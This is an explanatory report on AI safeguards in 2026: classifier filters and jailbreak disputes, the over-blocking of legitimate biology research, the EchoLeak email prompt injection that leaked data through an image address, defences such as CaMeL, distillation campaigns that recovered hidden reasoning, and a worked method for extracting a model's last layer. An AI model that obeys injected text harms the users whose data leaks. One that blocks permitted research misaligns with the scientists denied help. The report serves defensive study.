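On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with much wider filters than its earlier models. The filters cover most of biology and chemistry, along with hacking and attempts to copy the model through its answers. The service now passes a flagged request to a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user, instead of refusing it. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

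Anthropic had blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer certain this was enough. Models could do more real laboratory science, and well-resourced groups might seek help with risky research without ever mentioning a weapon. In its system card, the safety document published with a model, Anthropic judged that the model behind Fable 5 could significantly help such groups if it had no safeguards.

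Bounty hunters spent more than 1,000 hours on attacks before the launch and found no universal jailbreak, though AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Soon afterwards a hacker announced a jailbreak, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real one. The two sides had no agreed standard for settling the dispute.

A more consequential dispute followed within days. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

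The jailbreak involved hacking, not weapons, but the argument about it applies to both. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any supplier, and that recalling models over narrow ones would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It aimed instead to make jailbreaks narrow or very hard to find, and to catch the rest through monitoring. It later reported that much weaker models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

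The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also causes more false alarms in routine programming and debugging.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also explains why some jailbreaks matter less than others. The company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets answers only from within this margin. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous task, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. With Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, Anthropic is drafting a scale that would score a jailbreak on four points:

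- how much it adds to what an attacker could do with other tools
- how many different harmful tasks it unlocks
- how little skill and effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others could find or obtain it

A common scale would help, because a count of "jailbreaks" mixes trivial findings with disastrous ones. But the companies drafting it have an interest in how it treats their products. A supplier can lower the first score by showing that a rival's model would give the same help. Even if that is true, the public may still be exposed to both models.

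By August, Anthropic had narrowed the wide safety margin for biology by rewriting the rules with the help of outside experts and retraining the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model in the company's tests. People could again ask Fable 5 to explain their lab results or help them study. For hacking, however, Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1, released with a system card in September, because the model had become better at hacking. Anthropic says the new safeguards still produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, and that it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak.

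### The burden on researchers

People who work on the filtered subjects are the most likely to be blocked by these filters, but an average over all traffic hides this. In the invented service above, suppose that one request in 1,000 is about advanced chemistry and that the filter wrongly blocks 26% of those, as the first usable version did with the GPQA questions. Chemists would then lose 2,600 of their 10,000 daily requests, and these would make up about a quarter of the service's false alarms.

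Fable 5 made this worse at launch. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions went to the weaker model. Even after the August changes, Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, now Opus 5. If strong models can speed up the search for treatments, blocking them harms patients as well as scientists.

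Anthropic replies that the same knowledge often serves both legitimate research and weapons development. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Someone planning a weapon can therefore present the work as ordinary research. Missing an attacker could cause a catastrophe, which is worse than the time a scientist loses when wrongly blocked. The company also argues that without a broad filter it would have had to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months, and that an answer from a weaker model is better than a refusal.

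The reply is fairly convincing for someone whose homework question triggers the filter. It is less convincing for a toxicologist, because the filter is meant to stop that kind of request, and better training will not change this. Such researchers need exemptions. Anthropic has begun to offer them to researchers it has vetted, and how much the filter hinders this work depends on how quickly and widely the company grants them.

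Better classifiers should still help with the genuine mistakes. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer errors on difficult chemistry while catching the same share of attacks. The August changes also suggest that many of Fable 5's early blocks were avoidable, since carefully rewriting the rules removed most of them within two months. Anthropic says the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but it published no catch rates for either version, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection, if any, the change removed.

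## An email that made an office assistant leak data

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could steal an organisation's private data by sending an email to one of its employees. The attack could work if the employee simply kept using Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside Outlook, Teams and other office programs, even if they never clicked on anything. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

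### How the data got out

Before answering a question, Copilot searches the user's emails and files for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how this search could pick up a stranger's email and put it next to internal documents. The email contained instructions, written to look like ordinary business text, that led the model to put sensitive information from its input into the web address of an image. When the answer appeared on screen, the user's program automatically tried to load the image, and the request carried the data to the attacker.

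Microsoft had defences against each part of this attack. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from answers, and the program loaded images only from approved sites. Each defence had a gap, and the researchers exploited the gaps together. For example, one approved site was a Microsoft service that would itself fetch addresses on other sites.

The programmer Simon Willison calls the underlying design problem a "lethal trifecta". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he writes that an attacker can steal data when a system has access to private information, reads text that the attacker may have written, and can communicate with the outside. Copilot could not send emails on its own, so its channel to the outside was easy to overlook. It could only write an answer, but displaying the answer was enough to send a request.

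Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft privately, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything. The public learned of it on 11 June. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while its rating was 7.5 in the US government's vulnerability database, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

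Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw against customers, SC Media reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The company benefits from saying so, but it was also well placed to check, because any stolen data would have passed through its own service. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" attack of its kind, although researchers carried it out to demonstrate the flaw in a real product.

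*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar Copilot flaw from February 2024, in which the victim still had to click a link. A later flaw called ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have seen nothing unusual on its own network. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no public evidence of victims.

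### Why the user is the victim

The user is the victim of a prompt injection like EchoLeak, unlike in a jailbreak, so some of the supplier's usual defences are less useful. Banning the user, as Anthropic could do with the GTG-1002 spies, would only punish the victim. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not help much either, because searching a mailbox or loading an image is usually harmless.

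Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described this problem early, in *Not what you've signed up for*, when researchers still mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The paper showed that text on a web page, invisible to the reader, could influence the Bing Chat assistant when it read the page. It also anticipated attacks on assistants that read and send email, including messages that would spread themselves from one assistant to the next.

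### Why the flaw may be permanent

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a box on a website, such as the one for a name. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

A language model does not separate instructions from data, because it only predicts what comes next in a single stream of text, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by the UK National Cyber Security Centre. Suppose a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. Both the recruiter's instruction and the hidden text affect the prediction, and nothing inside the model guarantees that it will treat only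 the recruiter's words as an instruction.

Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to ignore commands in it, but these measures only make the model less likely to obey them. David C therefore thinks the flaw may never be completely removed, and advises developers to treat a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant with powers that an outsider can trick it into using. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has also said the problem may never be fully solved. David C's argument applies to today's language models, so a different kind of model might not have the flaw. It also doesn't rule out making attacks succeed much less often.

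### How far training and detection have come

Suppliers train models on simulated attacks and add classifiers that look for injected instructions. OpenAI, for example, has built an automated attacker called GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, in August 2026 GPT-Red's attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time when they came directly from the user, but in OpenAI's tests of three versions of GPT-5.6, instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other material succeeded 2.94% to 3.77% of the time on average.

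Anthropic's figures show that an attack's chance of success depends heavily on the setting. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards, VentureBeat reports. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

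If each attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance, attackers would have reached a higher figure after only ten attempts:

1 − 0.822¹⁰ ≈ 86%.

So the attempts were not independent. Some tasks were probably easy to hijack, while no attack worked on others. An average over all tasks doesn't show this difference.

Safeguards made a larger difference in the browser. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, VentureBeat reports. In July, no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. Opus 4.8 had already reached zero in 129 browser environments with its safeguards on and its step-by-step reasoning off, so the improvement was smaller than the two rates suggest. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against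 Opus 4.8.

Suppliers use different attackers and tasks, so these numbers cannot be compared fairly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that tested 13 models in the same 41 scenarios. To win, a participant had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final answer. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of the summary it gave the user.

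The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the earlier conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom know so much, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injected text. But the rates are averages over all attempts, including those by beginners, and a skilled attacker can keep trying. Successes also kept rising in proportion to attempts, so the participants had not run out of attacks that worked.

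Even a low rate can be too high when attacks are cheap. Suppose an attacker sends an email to 10,000 people whose assistants each have a 0.5% chance of obeying it. The expected number of successful attacks is

10,000 × 0.005 = 50.

Attackers can also evade detection by rewriting their text until it passes. David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, since there are endless ways to rephrase an instruction. He recommends logging the agent's actions instead, because attackers often need several attempts, and a string of failed actions may reveal them.

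People also plant such instructions outside tests. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found them on public web pages and in other online sources. Finding planted text shows that someone intended an attack, but not that it worked. Successful thefts may be hard to count because the victim can receive a normal answer.

### Limiting what the agent can do

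A developer can also assume that some injections will work and limit the damage they do. David C passes on the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more power than that person. Under this rule, the bank's assistant from the threat model could not move money or open other clients' records while reading a stranger's email, because the stranger may not do those things.

The limits have to apply to the agent's tools. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a test in which researchers ran an agent in a closed compartment of a highly secure operating system, but let it keep every tool. Attacks in simulated banking and office-chat tasks succeeded in 48% of cases, compared with 52% without the compartment. The model, GPT-4o mini, was old and weak, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents. But the test shows that a secure compartment is of little use if the agent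 can still send money from inside it.

Stricter limits make an agent less useful. Microsoft's fixes for Copilot reportedly included an option to stop it from reading outside emails in some settings. That removes one part of the trifecta, but Copilot then can't help answer emails from customers.

### Asking the user first

An agent can ask for approval before it does anything sensitive. This can work well when requests are rare and easy to understand. In the experiments reported in *Learning to Inject* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, which interrupted the attacks.

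But people who have to approve everything soon approve without reading. Users also dislike the interruptions, and suppliers have been reducing them. Willison notes that in 2026 Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code on several paid plans to "auto mode", which asks programmers for permission less often. Approval would probably not have stopped EchoLeak either, since few developers would think to require permission for loading an image. Users cannot rely on checking afterwards, because an agent's record of its actions is often too long for a person to inspect.

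### CaMeL: separating commands from data

With the defences above, the model that reads untrusted text still controls what happens next. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a system that divides the work between two models. Willison had proposed a similar division in 2023, and he explains how CaMeL works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

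1. A planning model reads the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program: open the notes, find the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document, send it.
2. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program. It gives the notes to a second model, which has no tools and can only return the name and the address.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. The address keeps a label showing that it came from the notes.
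4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against written policies. It may send the document to a known colleague at once, but ask the user about an unfamiliar address.

Instructions hidden in the notes cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model never receives them. This is CaMeL's main guarantee, and it holds even if neither model recognises the attack. But an injection can still change a value, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLoT*. If the notes contain a false address for Bob, the program will run as planned and send the document to the wrong person unless a policy stops it.

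The policies are therefore essential. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes tests in which CaMeL blocked every attack when it checked the policies. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model.

Under CaMeL, Copilot's plan would have been to find relevant messages, summarise them and display the result, and EchoLeak needed no other step. So CaMeL would probably have stopped the attack only if someone had written a policy that treated displaying an outside image as sending data. Somebody has to foresee such ways of leaking data and keep the policies up to date, and Willison doubts that ordinary users can do this.

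### What the guarantee costs

The planning model has to write its program without seeing the material it will work on. The plan may fail if a file has an unexpected format or an email calls for an unanticipated step. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks that a main agent divided among specialised agents. Protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so better planning may reduce it further.

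CaMeL had greater drawbacks in other tests. In *SecureClaw* (2026), it let through none of 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the system the paper introduces. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test, which may have hurt its performance. *ToolFence* (2026) also reports that CaMeL was much slower than defences that filter text or add warnings to the model's instructions.

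Whether CaMeL is worth its drawbacks depends on how much one trusts the test results of unprotected models. In a separate benchmark with 949 attacks per model, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that, without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. These figures alone suggest that the strongest models gain little from CaMeL, but the benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, and people who adapt their attacks to a model succeed more often. CaMeL's guarantee also covers attacks nobody has tried yet.

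The guarantee can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent searched a database, another sent messages and a third coordinated them, each protected by CaMeL. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent included the retrieved text in its orders to the messaging agent, which trusted those orders and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data separately. Attacks on their benchmark then succeeded 0.0% of the time, compared with 0.2% when each agent had its own protection and 12.9% without CaMeL.

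Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen before deciding on each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for many possible screens in advance. The strongest models kept at most 57% of their usual performance, and an attacker could still steer the agent without giving it instructions. For example, if the plan includes closing cookie notices, a fake notice in an advertisement can get the agent to click it and land on a malicious site.

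### Agents that should not be deployed

David C advises that if a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains after all precautions, a language model may be the wrong tool. One such system is an assistant that reads messages from anyone, can search confidential files and can send information out without approval. Even if fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, the assistant is not safe, because the attacker decides how many messages to send. The supplier or customer should remove one of the three abilities, or restrict one with ordinary software that the model cannot override.

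An agent should also not act on a stranger's text when a single mistake would be severe or irreversible. A hijacked agent that can transfer savings, delete records or control machinery can do great harm even if it has no access to private data. For the bank, this rules out an assistant that reads incoming email and can move money without anyone's approval.

Some uses are unsuitable because the person who writes the text gains from the model's decision, as when job applicants write CVs or borrowers explain missed payments. An attacker needs only a better score, and CaMeL would treat that score as another value returned by the model that read the text. A person could use the model to find passages worth reading, but should not let it approve or reject anyone.

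Finally, separation cannot protect a task that requires the agent to follow instructions in untrusted text. In one test case from *The LLMbda Calculus*, the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file, which gave the file's author control of the tools. CaMeL is not designed to stop attacks on such tasks. A company that wants an agent to pay invoices should therefore take the payee and the maximum amount from its own records, and use the invoice only to check them.

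## Copying a model by collecting its answers

A rival can copy much of what a model does by asking it questions and keeping the answers. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and collected more than 16 million exchanges.

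Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is usually harmless. Suppliers distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Anthropic objected because the three companies had no permission and had used false accounts to get around its rules.

### How answers become a new model

A copier sends a large set of questions, such as programming tasks, to the stronger model and stores the replies. It then trains its own model to predict each reply, one token at a time. With enough examples, its model starts to answer new questions much as the stronger one does.

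The stronger model can also grade the answers of the model being trained. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. DeepSeek had Claude supply these scores by grading answers against written criteria.

Copying a model through its answers transfers its skills better than its safeguards. A copier wants useful answers, so its training data will contain few refusals. The supplier's classifiers are separate models, so training on Claude's answers doesn't copy them. Anthropic's research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject, because general reasoning is useful for both. Anthropic gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. A copier can add safeguards of its own.

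### What the three companies collected

MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about programming and using software tools. Anthropic detected this campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, collected more than 3.4 million exchanges. It was also interested in image recognition and agents that operate a computer.

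DeepSeek collected about 150,000 answers, less than 1% of the total. Some of its requests asked Claude for inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as questions about dissidents or party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics, a restriction that Claude itself does not have.

### Getting in through resellers

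Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The three companies got around this through proxy services, known as "transfer stations", which open accounts elsewhere and resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers, and when Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

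A reseller can also store the conversations that pass through it and sell them. Anthropic later found that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, had trained on conversations bought from such vendors. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. Anthropic believes the service was meant to collect conversations, because it offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own.

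Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers copying a model through bought conversations harder to stop than copying it directly. The supplier sees ordinary use, because the questions come from people doing real work and the copying happens later on somebody else's computers.

### Telling copiers from customers

Direct copying is easier to spot, but only by looking across many requests. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any analyst might write such a prompt, but Anthropic saw variations arrive tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

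The average account in the February campaigns was not especially busy:

16,000,000 / 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges.

An office worker could reach that in a few months. The evidence therefore came mostly from comparing accounts, as in the spying case. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Anthropic connected accounts with companies using network addresses and metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

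Anthropic described this evidence but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions. Repetition alone would be weak evidence, because a customer testing whether Claude suits its product may also send thousands of similar questions.

### Why copiers want the reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is especially valuable to a copier. Suppose the answer to a hard mathematics problem is a single number. A model trained on the number alone has almost nothing to imitate and may learn to guess. If the copier also has 500 tokens of working, its model can be trained to predict each one. The working also shows how to break the problem up and notice a mistake, which is useful for other problems too.

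Suppliers therefore hide or summarise the reasoning, and copiers try to get it back. DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, got Claude to write out its reasoning before the answer by adding an instruction to every request. According to Anthropic, one company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

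Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited a flaw in how Anthropic hid Claude's reasoning. The service gave customers a coded reference in place of the text, so that Claude could use its earlier reasoning later in the conversation. But the reference also worked in other conversations, where the companies could get Claude to turn it back into readable text.

### Stealing the numbers inside a model

Researchers had earlier studied model extraction, a more exact form of theft that recovers a model's parameters. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) traces the field to a 2016 paper by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, who recovered simple models from their predictions.

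For a very simple model, this takes only school algebra. Suppose a lender's service computes a score from income x and debt y as

s = ax + by + c.

The attacker does not know a, b or c. Asking about x = 0, y = 0 reveals c. Asking about x = 1, y = 0 gives a + c, and asking about x = 0, y = 1 gives b + c, so three questions are enough to copy the model perfectly.

A language model has billions of parameters and many steps that are not simple sums, so this method fails. Its last step, however, is simple. By then the model has condensed the text so far into a list of d numbers, written h. It multiplies h by a large table of parameters, W, which has one row for each token in its vocabulary. The result is a list of scores, z, that determines how likely each token is to come next:

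z = Wh.

A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens while d is only a few thousand. The 100,000 scores therefore cannot all vary independently, and the limits on how they vary reveal d.

Here is a toy model with five words and d = 2. The last three columns show the scores for three different prompts.

| Word | Row of W | h = (1, 2) | h = (3, 1) | h = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
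| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| bird | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| frog | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The attacker sees the scores but not W or h. The first two columns of scores are not multiples of each other, so d must be at least 2. The third column adds nothing new because it equals the second minus the first (for example, 3 − 1 = 2 for "cat" and 1 − 2 = −1 for "dog"). Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two columns. The number of independent columns, called the rank, therefore stays at 2, and the attacker learns that d = 2.

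In general, if the attacker puts n columns of scores into a table Q and the matching lists h into a table H, then

Q = WH, so rank(Q) ≤ d.

The two are equal once the attacker has at least d sufficiently varied prompts, provided that W itself has rank d, as it almost always does. The same table of scores reveals W, but only up to an unknown mixing of its columns. For any invertible d × d table G,

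Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h),

so W and WG can produce exactly the same scores, and the attacker can't tell which one the supplier uses.

Computers round their numbers, so in practice no column is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues instead measured how much the scores vary in each independent direction and looked for a sudden drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an openly available model, the drop came almost exactly at 2,048, the true value of d. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 instead of the official 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

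### What it cost, and how suppliers responded

OpenAI's API showed the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the chances of tokens they chose. By combining the two features, the researchers could bring any token into the top five and work out its score.

With OpenAI's permission, researchers found the hidden dimension of its ada model (1,024) for about $1 and extracted the whole last layer for about $4. For babbage (2,048), the costs were $2 and $12. Finding the hidden dimension of a version of GPT-3.5 cost $200. The researchers estimated that extracting its last layer would cost about another $2,000, but they did not do it. OpenAI confirmed the hidden dimensions and asked them not to publish the one for GPT-3.5.

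OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues proposed refusing requests that use both features at once, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Adding random noise to the scores would also work, but it would make them less accurate for customers.

The last layer is of little use without the rest of the model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the earlier layers. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) argues that the scores themselves limit what can be recovered, whatever the method. Distillation produces only an imitation of the model, but the imitation can work, so the companies that Anthropic accused could get what they wanted without recovering any parameters.

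### Larger campaigns later in 2026

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, reports Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. By September the figure was much higher. Anthropic's report that month attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them:

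| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The two figures for Alibaba cover different but overlapping periods. Some of the difference may come from July, since the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and some from accounts that Anthropic only later linked to Alibaba.

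Other suppliers have the same problem. Zhipu, for example, ran a campaign to copy the hacking skills of another American company's best model, and used Claude mainly to grade that model's answers. OpenAI has warned about distillation since early 2025, and Google published a report on it in 2026.

The US government took up the complaint in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused groups based mostly in China of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to copy American models. According to RTTNews, the government planned to share intelligence with suppliers, develop detection methods and look for ways to hold foreign companies accountable.

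On 8 September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint warning about Chinese companies' distillation of American models. It names six companies, including StepFun, which Anthropic's report did not cover. The agencies believe that the Chinese government probably knew about this, and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy.

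Some details in the warning are puzzling. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, though they don't explain this. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and build on for free.

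The agencies say Moonshot also took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kimi K3 had been released by early August, less than two months after Fable 5's launch, and Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 for part of that time. Any such data could therefore have been used only in the later stages of training.

### Other people's conversations

The later distillation campaigns also exposed the data of the copying companies' own customers. Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did something similar with selected users of programming tools.

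The users whose requests were forwarded had no reason to think an American company would receive their data. One Moonshot user, who Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about one person, including video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. A request forwarded by DeepSeek contained working login details for a Russian government database.

Xiaomi answered its users with its own model and later replayed their conversations through Claude to produce training data. The conversations included names, contact details and company information from hundreds of users. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered and then extended a free trial partly to collect such conversations, because most of the copying began as the trial was ending.

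### Defences and their drawbacks

A rate limit restricts how many requests an account can send. Suppose a supplier allows 100 exchanges a day. A copier with 24,000 accounts could still collect

24,000 × 100 = 2.4 million a day,

and would have 16 million within a week. A lower limit would slow it down, but would also annoy programmers whose tools send hundreds of requests in an afternoon. Rate limits are useful mainly because they force copiers to open more accounts, which gives investigators more connections to find.

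Identity checks make each new account harder to obtain. Anthropic now more strictly checks applicants to its education, security research and start-up programmes, which fraudsters had exploited most often. It can also demand proof of identity from the holder of an account that shows signs of being resold or used from an unsupported country. But a reseller can hire real people to pass the check or use a key stolen from a legitimate company.

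Banning accounts one by one achieves little. When Anthropic closed nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group of accounts, some of which had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind the accounts first, then act against all of them together.

Hiding the reasoning makes the collected answers less useful to copiers even when detection fails. Claude now summarises its reasoning. Since Fable 5.1, new API accounts also cannot edit the earlier parts of a conversation that contains hidden reasoning, because copiers often used such edits to expose it. Honest customers also see only the summary, so a developer has less to go on when working out why an agent deleted a file.

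Filters built for another purpose can also help prevent copying. Zhipu first tried to copy Fable 5's hacking skills, but the model's safeguards against hacking spoiled so many answers that Zhipu gave up. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, so that training on them is less useful. This could be effective because the copier may not notice. But an honest customer wrongly suspected of copying may not notice either, and could build a product on answers the supplier has deliberately made worse. A ban would be better for that customer, who could at least appeal it. The agencies say copiers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so the damage might fall mainly on customers who do not check.

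### What the contracts forbid

OpenAI's business terms already barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that took effect on 20 November is much more detailed. Customers may not use its models or their outputs to produce, prepare, select or supply training material for models intended as alternatives to OpenAI's. The ban covers:

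- training data, practice tasks and grading criteria
- scores, rankings, corrections and other feedback used in training
- the filtering or checking of somebody else's training data
- attempts to extract protected reasoning

The restriction applies even if the customer does the work for someone else and never trains a model. It also applies if a customer collects answers for an innocent purpose and later supplies them for training, which would cover a reseller that sells its users' conversations. Companies now need OpenAI's approval before giving others direct access to its models. Customers may still use the models for research, evaluation and software development within these limits, and individual contracts can allow exceptions.

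Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids using Claude's outputs to train any AI model without permission, even one that doesn't compete with Claude. It also forbids unauthorised resale and access from unsupported regions.

OpenAI's wording is hard to apply when a customer copies a model for its own use. Suppose an insurer pays OpenAI for a large model to sort its mail, then uses the answers to train a small model that does the same job more cheaply. The insurer doesn't sell AI, but its small model replaces a service it used to buy from OpenAI. Whether the small model counts as a "substitute" may depend on the exceptions in the insurer's contract. Under Anthropic's wording, the insurer would clearly have to ask permission.

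Contract terms are also weak against the companies that Anthropic accused. A company that buys conversations from a reseller may never have agreed to the supplier's terms. The supplier can close the reseller's accounts but can't take back the conversations.

### Theft, competition or a safety risk

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. The Chinese embassy dismissed the White House's accusations in April as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. By September, China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

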